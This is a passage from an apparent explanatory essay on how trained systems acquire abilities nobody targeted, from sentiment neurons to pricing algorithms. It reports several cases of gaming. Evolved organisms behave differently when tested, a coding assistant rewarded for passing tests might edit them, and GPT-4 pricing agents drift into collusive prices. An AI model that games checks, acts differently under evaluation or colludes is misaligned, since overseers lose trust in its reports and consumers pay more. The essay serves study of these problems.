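Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received those inputs. When Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that performed tasks that boosted their speed only some of the time, so they had a fair chance of passing. He solved the problem by tracking how fast each family line copied itself in the normal environment.

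The collection doesn't show how often such surprises happen. Its organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as "greatest hits". Nobody submitted the many experiments that went as expected. Lehman and colleagues suggest a separate survey to measure how common surprises are.

There is also an opposite bias, toward underreporting. Lehman and colleagues point out that research papers usually omit surprises because they seem subjective, have little to do with the question under study, or happened in failed attempts that nobody writes up. Bird and Layzell do report how many runs they made, but not how many of the ten failures picked up radio signals.

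Lists of accidental computers also overrepresent positive results, because a settings file makes a better conference paper if it turns out to be Turing-complete. Dullien's plain table is a rare published example in which an unintended capability is absent. The well-known stories about language models were selected in a similar way, since a translation model's inability to play chess is not newsworthy. The reported cases prove that unintended capabilities occur and give some idea of the forms they take. Estimating how common they are would require choosing a list of capabilities in advance, testing many models for all of them, and publishing the failures too.

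### How far the comparison goes

The older cases resemble machine learning in two main ways. First, the unintended capabilities came from general-purpose parts. Templates and transistors can do far more than their designers intended, and so can a neural network with billions of adjustable parameters. Second, outsiders often found the capabilities first. Unruh did not design C++ templates, and the team that computed with page faults worked at Dartmouth, not Intel, though Intel helped fund it. Users discovered the chess player within a day of its release. In the evolution experiments, by contrast, the people running the experiments found the surprises themselves, usually because they looked at more than the score.

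But the C++ compiler calculated primes only because Unruh supplied the method. The person who played chess against GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct supplied only the moves so far, and the skill was in the model's parameters. Turing completeness describes what people could make a system do with enough effort. It gives little reason to expect any particular skill, so the general design of neural networks can't explain why a model plays chess unless the explanation also includes the training.

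Thompson's and Layzell's circuits are closer to trained models. Like game-playing agents that invent tool use, they acquired their abilities through repeated scoring and adjustment. They also used things around them that nobody had listed as inputs. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced their radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance what simulated sensors can detect. The radio waves were already in the laboratory, much as translated sentences were already in PaLM's web pages. Still, each experiment had one narrow goal, and the circuits' odd methods all served it. The experiments show that an automatic process can reach a goal by means that nobody considered, but they are weaker evidence that training a model for one product will give it the skills for another.

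The computational power of C++ templates and page faults was also latent in fixed rules from the start. Veldhuizen's argument applies to every compiler that follows the C++ rules and sets no limit on template instantiation. Training, by contrast, changes what a model can do, so testing one model may reveal little about its successor, even if the two have the same architecture.

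## Abilities learned as a means to prediction

Pretraining adjusts a language model only to lower its prediction loss. Such models still learn to translate and play chess, because text depends on things it doesn't state, such as the writer's mood or the position of the pieces on a board. Inferring these things improves the model's predictions.

### Inferring what produced the text

Suppose a company trains a model on product reviews. Some reviewers are pleased with what they bought and others are not. Statisticians call the reviewer's mood a *latent variable*, meaning a quantity that shapes the data without appearing in it. Here are made-up probabilities for the next word after "I have used it twice and it is":

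| Reviewer | Share of reviews | "great" | "useless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Displeased | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

A model that ignores mood can only give the average probability, which for "useless" is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.048.

Now suppose the review began with "The strap broke", which 20% of displeased reviewers write and only 1% of pleased ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this reviewer is displeased is

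$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.20}{0.20 \times 0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.01} \approx 0.83$$

A model that takes this into account gives "useless" a probability of about 0.17. If that word does come next, the loss on it is 1.78, where the cruder model would have had 3.04. In general, with $z$ standing for the latent variable, the best prediction is

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_z P(\text{next} \mid z, \text{text})\,P(z \mid \text{text})$$

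The last factor is an inference about the hidden cause. Nobody has to program this inference or label any review as happy or unhappy. If a number inside the network happens to drop slightly after words like "broke" and "refund", and a lower value makes "useless" more probable, then strengthening both connections reduces the loss, so the training algorithm keeps strengthening them over millions of reviews.

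The argument shows only that a perfect predictor must behave as if it had inferred the hidden cause. Real models are imperfect and have limited capacity. They tend to learn whatever reduces loss the most, so a latent variable that matters in every review is more likely to be learned than one that matters in a few. A model may also get most of the improvement in prediction from a shortcut, such as counting unhappy words in reviews. Researchers have to examine a model's internals to find out whether it infers the hidden cause or relies on a shortcut.

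### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a network for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews, solely to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character). The network had 4,096 *units*, numbers it updated after each character to keep a running summary of the review.

The researchers then left the network unchanged and fitted a weighted sum of its units to sentences that people had labelled as positive or negative. This method correctly classified 91.8% of sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection from film reviews. The previous best, a combination of 30 models, scored 90.2%. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the new method needed only 232 labelled sentences to match the previous best, while the older systems used 6,920.

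The weighted sum relied on surprisingly few of the units, and on one in particular. On a different set of film reviews, from IMDB, Radford and his co-authors ignored the other 4,095 units and called a review positive if this unit's value was above a threshold. This was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% when they used all the units. The unit also seemed to respond to more than single words. In a sentence complaining that 99.8 percent of something "got lost in the film", its value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral.

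None of this proves that the network used the unit to predict text. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) explains that information can be present in a model without having any function, so researchers change something inside the model and observe the effect on its output. Radford and his co-authors had also done this, holding the unit at +1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. The reviews were mostly positive at +1 and mostly negative at −1. Some of the negative reviews included praise, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

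The skill was fairly narrow. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the system scored 95.2%, slightly below a simple method that counts short word sequences, and it did poorly at judging whether two image captions meant the same thing. It is also unclear why so much of the information ended up in one neuron. *Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2025) re-examines this neuron's predictive ability and advises caution about reading meanings into individual neurons.

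The ability was only partly accidental, though people often describe it as an accident. The researchers wrote that they chose Amazon reviews because they wanted a good representation of sentiment, and they would presumably have chosen other text otherwise. So they targeted the ability through the data, though not through the objective. The part that OpenAI called very surprising was that the model had learned such a readable feature.

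### A board inferred from a list of moves

Othello offers a cleaner test, because the latent variable is known exactly. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a straight line, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one. A written list of moves gives the squares but not the colours of the discs, which can change many times during a game, so one has to work out the colours to know which moves are legal.

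In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, the small model mentioned earlier, on 20 million lists of random moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal about 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another version, leaving out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the omitted games was only 0.02%.

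The researchers looked for the board with a *probe*, a small separate network that predicts what is on each square from the model's internal numbers. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. Kendiukhov points out that a powerful probe may work out the board itself, which would make the model look more capable than it is. But the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of squares when the researchers attached it to an untrained model, so the low error rate is mostly due to the model's training.

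The team then tested whether the model used its internal board to predict moves. They adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and then let the model continue. If the model used its board, its predicted moves should be legal on the altered board rather than the real one. They nearly always were, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The result held even for positions that no sequence of legal moves can reach.

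Simple probes, which use only a weighted sum, had failed in this first study. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that they failed because the model records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This is convenient for a model that predicts moves for both sides. With the labels changed to match, simple probes worked almost perfectly, and adding a single vector to the model's activations could change which player a disc was recorded as belonging to.

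The later finding that the model computes its board from many rules of thumb is consistent with these results. Local rules can together produce a usable board, and the interventions show that the model uses that board. The finding does make it less safe to assume that the model would cope with positions unlike those in its training games.

### Parts that serve several tasks

A model can also gain an ability because two tasks use the same parts of it. In 2016 Google was replacing separate translation models for each pair of languages with one network for many languages, which Johnson, Schuster, Le and colleagues (2016) describe in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*. They put a marker giving the target language at the start of each sentence, and otherwise trained the network as usual, to predict the words of human translations.

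Since the marker can name any language, a user can ask for a pair that the network never saw in training. The team tried this with Portuguese and Spanish. All the training pairs had English on one side. These are the BLEU scores for translating from Portuguese into Spanish:

| System | Saw Portuguese–Spanish pairs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One network, trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | No | 21.6 |
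| One network, trained on both languages to and from English | No | 24.8 |
| Two steps, through English | No | 30.9 |
| Separate model for this pair | Yes | 31.5 |
| The second network, with some further training on this pair | Yes | 31.8 |

The network could translate directly between the two languages, but its score of 24.8 was clearly worse than the score for translating through English. Between Spanish and Japanese, which have much less in common, direct translation scored about 9 and translation through English scored 18.

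The network can probably translate from Portuguese to Spanish without training on that pair because it uses the same two parts for every language, one to read the source sentence and one to write the translation. If a Portuguese sentence and its English equivalent produce similar internal numbers, the writing part can use what it learned from translating English into Spanish. Researchers plotted the internal numbers for sentences in English, Japanese and Korean and found that many of them clustered by meaning. In a similar plot for Portuguese and Spanish, some sentences from the untrained pair lay apart from the rest, and the network tended to translate those worse.

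PaLM acquired the ability differently, because its training data contained stray translations for the languages involved. Google's team knew which language pairs it had included in training, so the ability was untargeted in the first two networks. By the last row of the table, the ability had become a target.

Language models contain a more general shared part, called an *induction head*, that completes repeated patterns. One component records which word came before each position in a text. If the text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and "Mrs" comes up again, a second component uses this record to find "Okafor" and make it more probable. Many documents repeat names and phrases, so the mechanism helps with prediction almost everywhere. According to Kendiukhov, it also underlies much of a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt.

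Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and found that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, as induction heads formed. Before the change, earlier text improved the models' predictions by less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss used here). Afterwards it improved them by about 0.4 nats, which corresponds to giving the right word about one and a half times the probability. Customers who paste three sample invoices into a prompt and ask for a fourth are relying on a mechanism that formed in training because documents contain repetition. Abilities can also arise when a model combines simpler skills it has already learned.

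### Age, sex and race in medical images

Images also contain latent variables, including some that specialists can't see. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained Google networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks estimated patients' ages to within 3.3 years on average. They predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that given a random man's photograph and a random woman's, they could tell which was which 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Doctors had not thought either age or sex could be measured from such a photograph.

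Gichoya, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Radiologists are not known to be able to do this. Body-mass index, breast density and the mix of diseases explained little of the result. The networks could still predict race after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

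In both cases, the researchers trained the networks to predict labelled age, sex or race, so the abilities were, strictly speaking, intended, although they are popular examples of unintended capabilities. Nobody had foreseen that the pictures contained this information.

A company that sells software for reading scans may train it only to agree with radiologists, but the software may also learn to recognise a patient's race. If a diagnosis is more common in one racial group in the training data, recognising the group helps to predict the diagnosis, so training may produce that ability without any label for race. It is hard to establish whether this has happened in a given product. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones, Bernhardt and Winzeck (2023) concluded that recovering race from a disease-detection network's internal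 features is not enough to show that the network uses race in its diagnoses, which is much the same problem as with probes for Othello.

### Remembering secrets

Some text has no hidden cause that a model could infer. For example, nothing else in an email helps a model predict the digits of a credit card number, so the model can lower its loss on them only by memorising them.

Carlini, who later played chess against GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, had worked on this problem with Liu, Erlingsson and colleagues in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). They put random phrases, which they called canaries, into a model's training data and afterwards checked whether the model found them more probable than other phrases of the same form. If there are $|R|$ possible phrases and the canary comes out at a certain rank among them, its *exposure* is

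$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

A canary containing a random nine-digit number has a billion possible versions. If the model ranks the true version first, the exposure is about 30, and an attacker can extract the number by searching for the most probable version. If the true version ranks in the middle, the exposure is 1, and the model has probably not memorised it.

"The Secret Sharer" tested several models, including Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in Gmail and was trained on the email of millions of users. Even when a canary, a random phrase planted to test memorization, was inserted into the training data 10,000 times, its exposure reached only about 10. This ranked it roughly in the top thousandth of possible phrases, which is far from enough to extract it. However, real credit card and social security numbers were recovered from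 a smaller model trained on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron.

Memorisation began early in training, while the model was still improving on new text, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. The ability to recite a secret is clearly untargeted, because the company would much prefer the model not to have it.

### Visual tasks in a video generator

In its 2017 post about the sentiment neuron, OpenAI suggested that training a large network to predict the next frame of videos might produce useful representations of objects, scenes and actions. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li, Vicol and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested a commercial video generator, Veo 3, on tasks that have little to do with making attractive clips.

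Researchers gave Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and it generated a video in which the picture changed. To test maze-solving, for example, they asked it to move a marker from the start to the goal without crossing a wall. Given ten attempts per maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. It could also trace the edges of objects, scoring 0.77 on a standard measure, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system.

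The general explanation is the same as for text. A generator that keeps track of where one object ends and another begins will make fewer errors when the objects move. It is less clear that this explains maze solving, because videos of people solving mazes may well have been in the training data. The service also uses a language model to rewrite users' prompts, and that model could in principle have supplied some of the solutions. The team found that a language model could not reliably solve several of the key tasks from the picture alone. They say Google had not explicitly trained Veo for the tasks, but this is hard for anyone else to confirm because Google has published little about the data.

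### Protein design

Protein design is the most impressive recent case and one of the hardest to classify. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Designing one means finding a shape that will do a job and a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could do this using reasoning and code.

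*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment, the main one, in which GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five human proteins. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 attached, with at least one success for each target. But GPT-6.2 supplied only the shapes. A specialised program chose the amino acids, and two others picked which designs to make. In another experiment, the model was given shapes and wrote the sequences itself, and its designs attached 85% of the time for one target and 62% for another. OpenAI's best internal model was poor at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence alone, with an average score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.93 for a specialised system.

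"Intrinsic" here means that the models generated the designs without calling on specialised biology models. A model can have an intrinsic ability in this sense even if its developer trained it hard for exactly that ability. OpenAI says that the models' written reasoning and code suggest they draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. If that fully explains the ability, protein design is a case of transfer from other subjects. But OpenAI has targeted protein engineering elsewhere. *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes GPT-4b micro, a small model specialised for protein engineering, and *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* presents a series of life sciences models whose subjects include protein engineering.

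Tu (2026), an outside researcher, provides some of the missing evidence in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, which tests whether models learned from databases of protein sequences or only from what people write about proteins. Well-known proteins are unsuitable for this test because papers print their sequences. Tu therefore chose 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms), all from families with unknown functions and at most three papers each. He gave each model the beginning of a sequence and asked for the next amino acid, then did the same with the sequence shuffled. The difference in accuracy measures how much the model has learned about the order of the amino acids.

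Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real sequences and 9% on the shuffled ones, a larger gap than that of any open specialised model in the test. The gap was about one or two points for the two GPT-6.2 models and near zero for Gemini and the open-weight models, so an ordinary crawl of the web is probably not enough to teach this ability. The newest Claude models did better on larger protein families, which is consistent with having learned from the sequences. They could also predict proteins first published after their training data ended, so they had not merely memorised individual entries. Tu's conclusion that Anthropic trained them on sequences at scale seems right, and Anthropic is unlikely to have done that without an interest in proteins.

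The test suggests that OpenAI did not target protein design in GPT-6.2, but it covers only sequence data. OpenAI could have trained the model on protein structures, or rewarded it for solving design problems, without teaching it to continue obscure sequences. It is therefore unknown whether OpenAI targeted protein design in this model.

Other researchers doubt that these abilities owe much to general reasoning. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on predicting protein shapes while checking for memorisation, and thinks that recent models have seen large amounts of biological data. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents predict shapes reasonably well when they can search protein databases, and much less well when they can't. Both papers concern predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, which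 is a different task from design and the one OpenAI's models were weakest at.

### How a byproduct became Codex

Developers sometimes later target an ability that first appeared without being targeted. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on general text, and early users found that it could write simple Python programs from a description. Chen, Tworek, Jun and colleagues (2021) recall in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that this was exciting because OpenAI had not explicitly trained GPT-3 to write code. The web pages in its training data included some code and explanations of it, and predicting those pages well required a little programming ability.

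GPT-3 learned to program only a little. OpenAI researchers wrote 164 programming problems with automatic tests, and GPT-3 solved essentially none of them on the first try. They then trained models on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The largest, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems, and a version with further training on self-contained functions solved 37.7%. A descendant of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant.

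Models that started from GPT-3 learned faster than models trained on code from scratch but, surprisingly, ended up no better, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. GPT-3's accidental coding ability mattered mainly because it showed OpenAI that a coding product was worth building. OpenAI has deliberately trained for coding ability in every coding product it has sold since.

### Taking the data away

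Most of the evidence so far comes from finding an ability and then inferring its origin. A more direct test is to remove the suspected data, train the model again and see whether the ability disappears. Google did this on a small scale with the stray translations in PaLM's data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published test of this kind on a dangerous subject.

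Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first filtered out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. A search flagged documents containing words from a blocklist, and in some versions a small language model then classified the flagged documents by whether they were about the subject. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

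The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology, in some tests not much better than guessing, while the team saw no decline in unrelated abilities. Models of this size, at least, therefore needed the removed data to acquire that knowledge. The knowledge was also hard to restore. When the team fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the existing safeguards that companies add after pretraining. This would be expected if those safeguards mostly suppress an ability the model still has, while filtering keeps the model from acquiring it.

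A filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or let the model search for it. The tests measured knowledge, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and gave much less evidence about whether a model could help with practical laboratory work. The models were also small by commercial standards. A larger one might reconstruct some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, as Google's translator translated Portuguese into Spanish without training on any examples of that language pair.

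The test is also easier to run on some abilities than on others. Facts about a particular pathogen are mostly found in documents that a filter can recognise. Every review contains evidence of the reviewer's mood, so a filter could not remove that evidence without removing all the training data. A company that sells a coding assistant would have the same problem with many of the skills used in hacking, because the assistant learns them from code it needs for training.

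## Abilities learned as a means to reward

Filtering can keep a model from learning a skill out of documents. In reinforcement learning, however, the system generates its own examples by trying things, and the company decides only which results earn reward. If $P_\theta(m)$ is the probability that a system with parameters $\theta$ uses method $m$, training tries to increase the average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_m P_\theta(m)\, R(\text{result of } m)$$

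This formula rewards a result regardless of the method used to reach it. A coding assistant rewarded for passing tests might understand the program, try small changes until one works, or edit the tests. All three methods earn the same reward unless the company has blocked editing the tests. Training can strengthen any skill that makes the rewarded result more likely, though people dispute whether Claude Mythos Preview became good at hacking this way. Rewards for profit, clicks or users' approval don't depend on the method either. A system rewarded for clicks can learn what readers care about, or which misleading headlines they fall for.

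The main limit is that training can only strengthen methods the model tries. If a model has a 1% chance of using a method on each attempt, 16 attempts have about a 15% chance of including it. If the chance is one in a million, they almost certainly won't. Complicated skills therefore tend to develop in stages, with each stage making the next easier to find by chance.

### Hide-and-seek

The clearest staged example comes from a 2019 experiment in which OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes, walls and ramps. According to OpenAI, the hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents lost points for straying too far from the play area, but gained none for touching an object. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the approximate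 number of games before each new strategy appeared:

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early games | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the forts and climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps away and lock them in place |
| 390 million | Seekers climb onto boxes and ride them around the arena |
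| 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes before the seekers can move |

Each success by one side reduced the other side's reward, so both sides always had something new to learn. For comparison, OpenAI trained other agents, without opponents, to seek out unfamiliar situations. These agents mostly pushed objects around with no apparent purpose.

As with the sentiment neuron, the researchers partly targeted tool use, but through the surroundings instead of the reward. They wanted to see whether competition would produce it, and presumably put ramps and boxes in the arena for that reason. Riding on boxes is a better example of an unintended ability. Bowen Baker, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected it. It was possible only because the simulation let an agent move a box while standing on it.

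The abilities that OpenAI's agents learned by playing hide-and-seek were real but narrow. When OpenAI gave the agents other tasks, such as building a shelter in a different setting, this training helped only a little. The agents could move objects precisely during a game, but they needed a lot more training to use that skill elsewhere.

### Two pricing algorithms

Pricing is the best-studied commercial case. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms selling competing products that each cost 1 to make. In every period, each firm's algorithm picks one of 15 prices, and a formula determines how many customers buy from each firm. The algorithms have no built-in information about demand and can't communicate, and each one's reward is its own firm's profit.

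The formula gives the following sales and profits per period for 1,000 potential customers:

| Price charged by both firms | Customers per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive: neither can gain by changing its price just once) | 471 | 223 |
| 1.78 (a typical price that the algorithms learned) | 414 | 323 |
| 1.92 (what a single owner of both firms would charge) | 365 | 337 |

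When both firms charge 1.78, each has an incentive to undercut the other. A firm that drops its price to 1.58 while its rival stays at 1.78 earns 355 in that period, 32 more than before.

The algorithms use a simple method called *Q-learning*. Each one keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two firms could have charged in the last period (225 rows) and a column for each price it could charge now. An entry $Q(s,p)$ estimates the total future profit from charging price $p$ in situation $s$, with later profits counting for slightly less. After each period, the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

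$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit it has just made and $s'$ is the new situation. In the main experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.15 and $\delta$ was 0.95. The algorithms choose prices at random at first, then more and more often pick the price with the highest entry.

Suppose that the entry for undercutting is 6,460, and that the best entry in the situation that follows is 6,200, because the rival usually responds with a low price. The new value is 0.85 × 6,460 + 0.15 × (355 + 0.95 × 6,200), or about 6,428. The entry falls even though undercutting has just paid off. After enough such updates, the algorithm stops undercutting without needing any explicit instruction about price wars.

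The algorithms' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning settings. The figure was 85% in the main experiment, but fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

To find out why the algorithms did not undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. If the starting price was 1.78, the rival typically responded by dropping to about 1.54, and prices took five to seven periods to recover. With both firms then charging about 1.55, the one that had cut its price lost more in the second period than it had gained in the first. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers set the algorithms to give future profits much less weight, profits fell to 16% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, as one would expect if the prospect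 of later losses had been keeping prices high.

The ability to keep prices high together is an untargeted capability by the definition used so far, because a firm would reward its algorithm for profit even if the firm had never heard of collusion. Consistently charging those prices is a propensity, but the two are hard to separate in a system that always takes the action with the highest value in its table.

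### Do the algorithms punish each other?

Economists usually reserve *collusion* for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding and punishing each other. High prices can also persist because pricing algorithms never learn that undercutting competitors would be more profitable, which some researchers call spurious collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically that firms using Q-learning can keep charging high prices once they stop experimenting, and derives a minimum probability that this will happen.

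Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested the punishment explanation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same simulated market, switched off learning, and repeated the forced price cut. The rival cut its price in nearly every pair, and the one-period forced cut lost money in 92% of pairs, so the original finding replicates.

When one algorithm was instead forced to raise its price, the rival also responded with a cut in 960 pairs. A cartel has no reason to punish a member for charging more. In about nine pairs out of ten, prices returned to the same point or cycle from all 225 possible situations, so their recovery after a cut is weak evidence of a strategy. Calvano and colleagues had argued that a system merely returning to a stable state would not respond to a small price cut with a bigger one. That argument looks weaker because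 prices also drop after an increase.

The researchers also calculated the best possible response to each trained rival, including plans that keep undercutting for many periods. It earned 17.5% more on average than what the algorithm was doing. The rival's reaction makes a single, isolated price cut unprofitable, but a better planner could still exploit it. (For five pairs trained by a procedure closer to the original one, the average gain was 10.4%.)

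The pairs' coordination did not transfer to new partners either. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, trained pairs averaged 0.67. When the researchers matched algorithms from different pairs without further learning, the average was 0.13. The ability to collude therefore seems to belong to two algorithms that trained together rather than to either one individually, so a test of one alone could miss it.

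This result may not extend to more sophisticated systems. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes neural-network agents that do seem to reward high prices and punish low ones. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their claims to simple, table-based Q-learning.

### From simulations to petrol stations

The most obvious objection is that Q-learning is too slow for real markets. With typical settings, the algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to converge, which is eight years if they change prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their algorithms in simulations first. But when they matched trained algorithms with new partners, profits fell from 85% of the way between competitive and monopoly levels to about 20%, which weakens the case for training in simulations.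 The algorithms then relearned in less than a tenth of the original time.

Learned coordination can also be fragile. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with the same amount of training, the average price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23 when they increased the number of possible prices from 15 to 200. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning algorithms that experiment enough do not collude at all, and notes that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

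German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought the software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

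Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, which should depend less on local conditions. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did.

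Assad and colleagues found no increase for stations without local competitors, or in small markets where only some stations adopted the software. Better demand prediction alone would not easily explain this pattern, because it would also benefit stations without competitors. The exact figures are less certain. An earlier working paper by Assad put the effect at 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software.

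Competition can soften without pricing software having learned to collude. In markets where every station adopted the software, stations became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, but a programmer could write that rule by hand. Rival stations might also have bought the same software, which could then coordinate their prices directly. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software companies. The study is good evidence that pricing software can raise prices, but much weaker evidence that the software learned to do so by itself.

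### Language models that set prices

Language models do not need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. They told each agent in everyday language to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or saying that the competitor was a machine. In each of 300 periods, an agent received recent prices and its own sales, wrote plans for its next turn and chose a price.

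Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. They rose most when the prompt only repeated the goal of profit, and total profits in those runs were close to those of a monopoly. Another prompt, which included the statement that undercutting usually increases sales, led to lower prices that were still above the competitive level. A version of the paper from August 2026 reports that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

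To test whether the agents' written plans affected their prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices, by about 5% of the monopoly markup on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount.

The experiment did not train these agents with a reward for profit; it only gave them profit as a goal in the prompt. Their pricing skill must have come from GPT-4's earlier training, perhaps from text about business. Fish and colleagues say it is still an open question what in that training leads models to avoid price wars. The prompts mostly changed the agents' propensity to undercut. Agents given the first prompt undercut less, though they too knew that lower prices sell more, as they confirmed when asked.

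*Institutional AI* (2026) summarises a related experiment in which firms run by language models, with a memory of past periods, divided several products between them without communicating. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which models communicated with each other to collude.

### Longer reasoning from a reward for right answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model, R1-Zero, to solve problems in mathematics, coding and logic. DeepSeek started from a base model and gave it no worked solutions. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. DeepSeek instructed the model to reason before answering but did not say how.

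The model wrote 16 answers to each question for the training algorithm to compare. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers in total. On AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

The model's answers also grew much longer. It increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step. DeepSeek had not rewarded any of this directly. It had intended to make the model better at reasoning through hard problems, but it had not specified the techniques, much as with Thompson's circuit.

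DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single answer. Nobody wanted this propensity, but it persisted because the reward did not depend on readability. For the later model R1, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

### New abilities or old ones?

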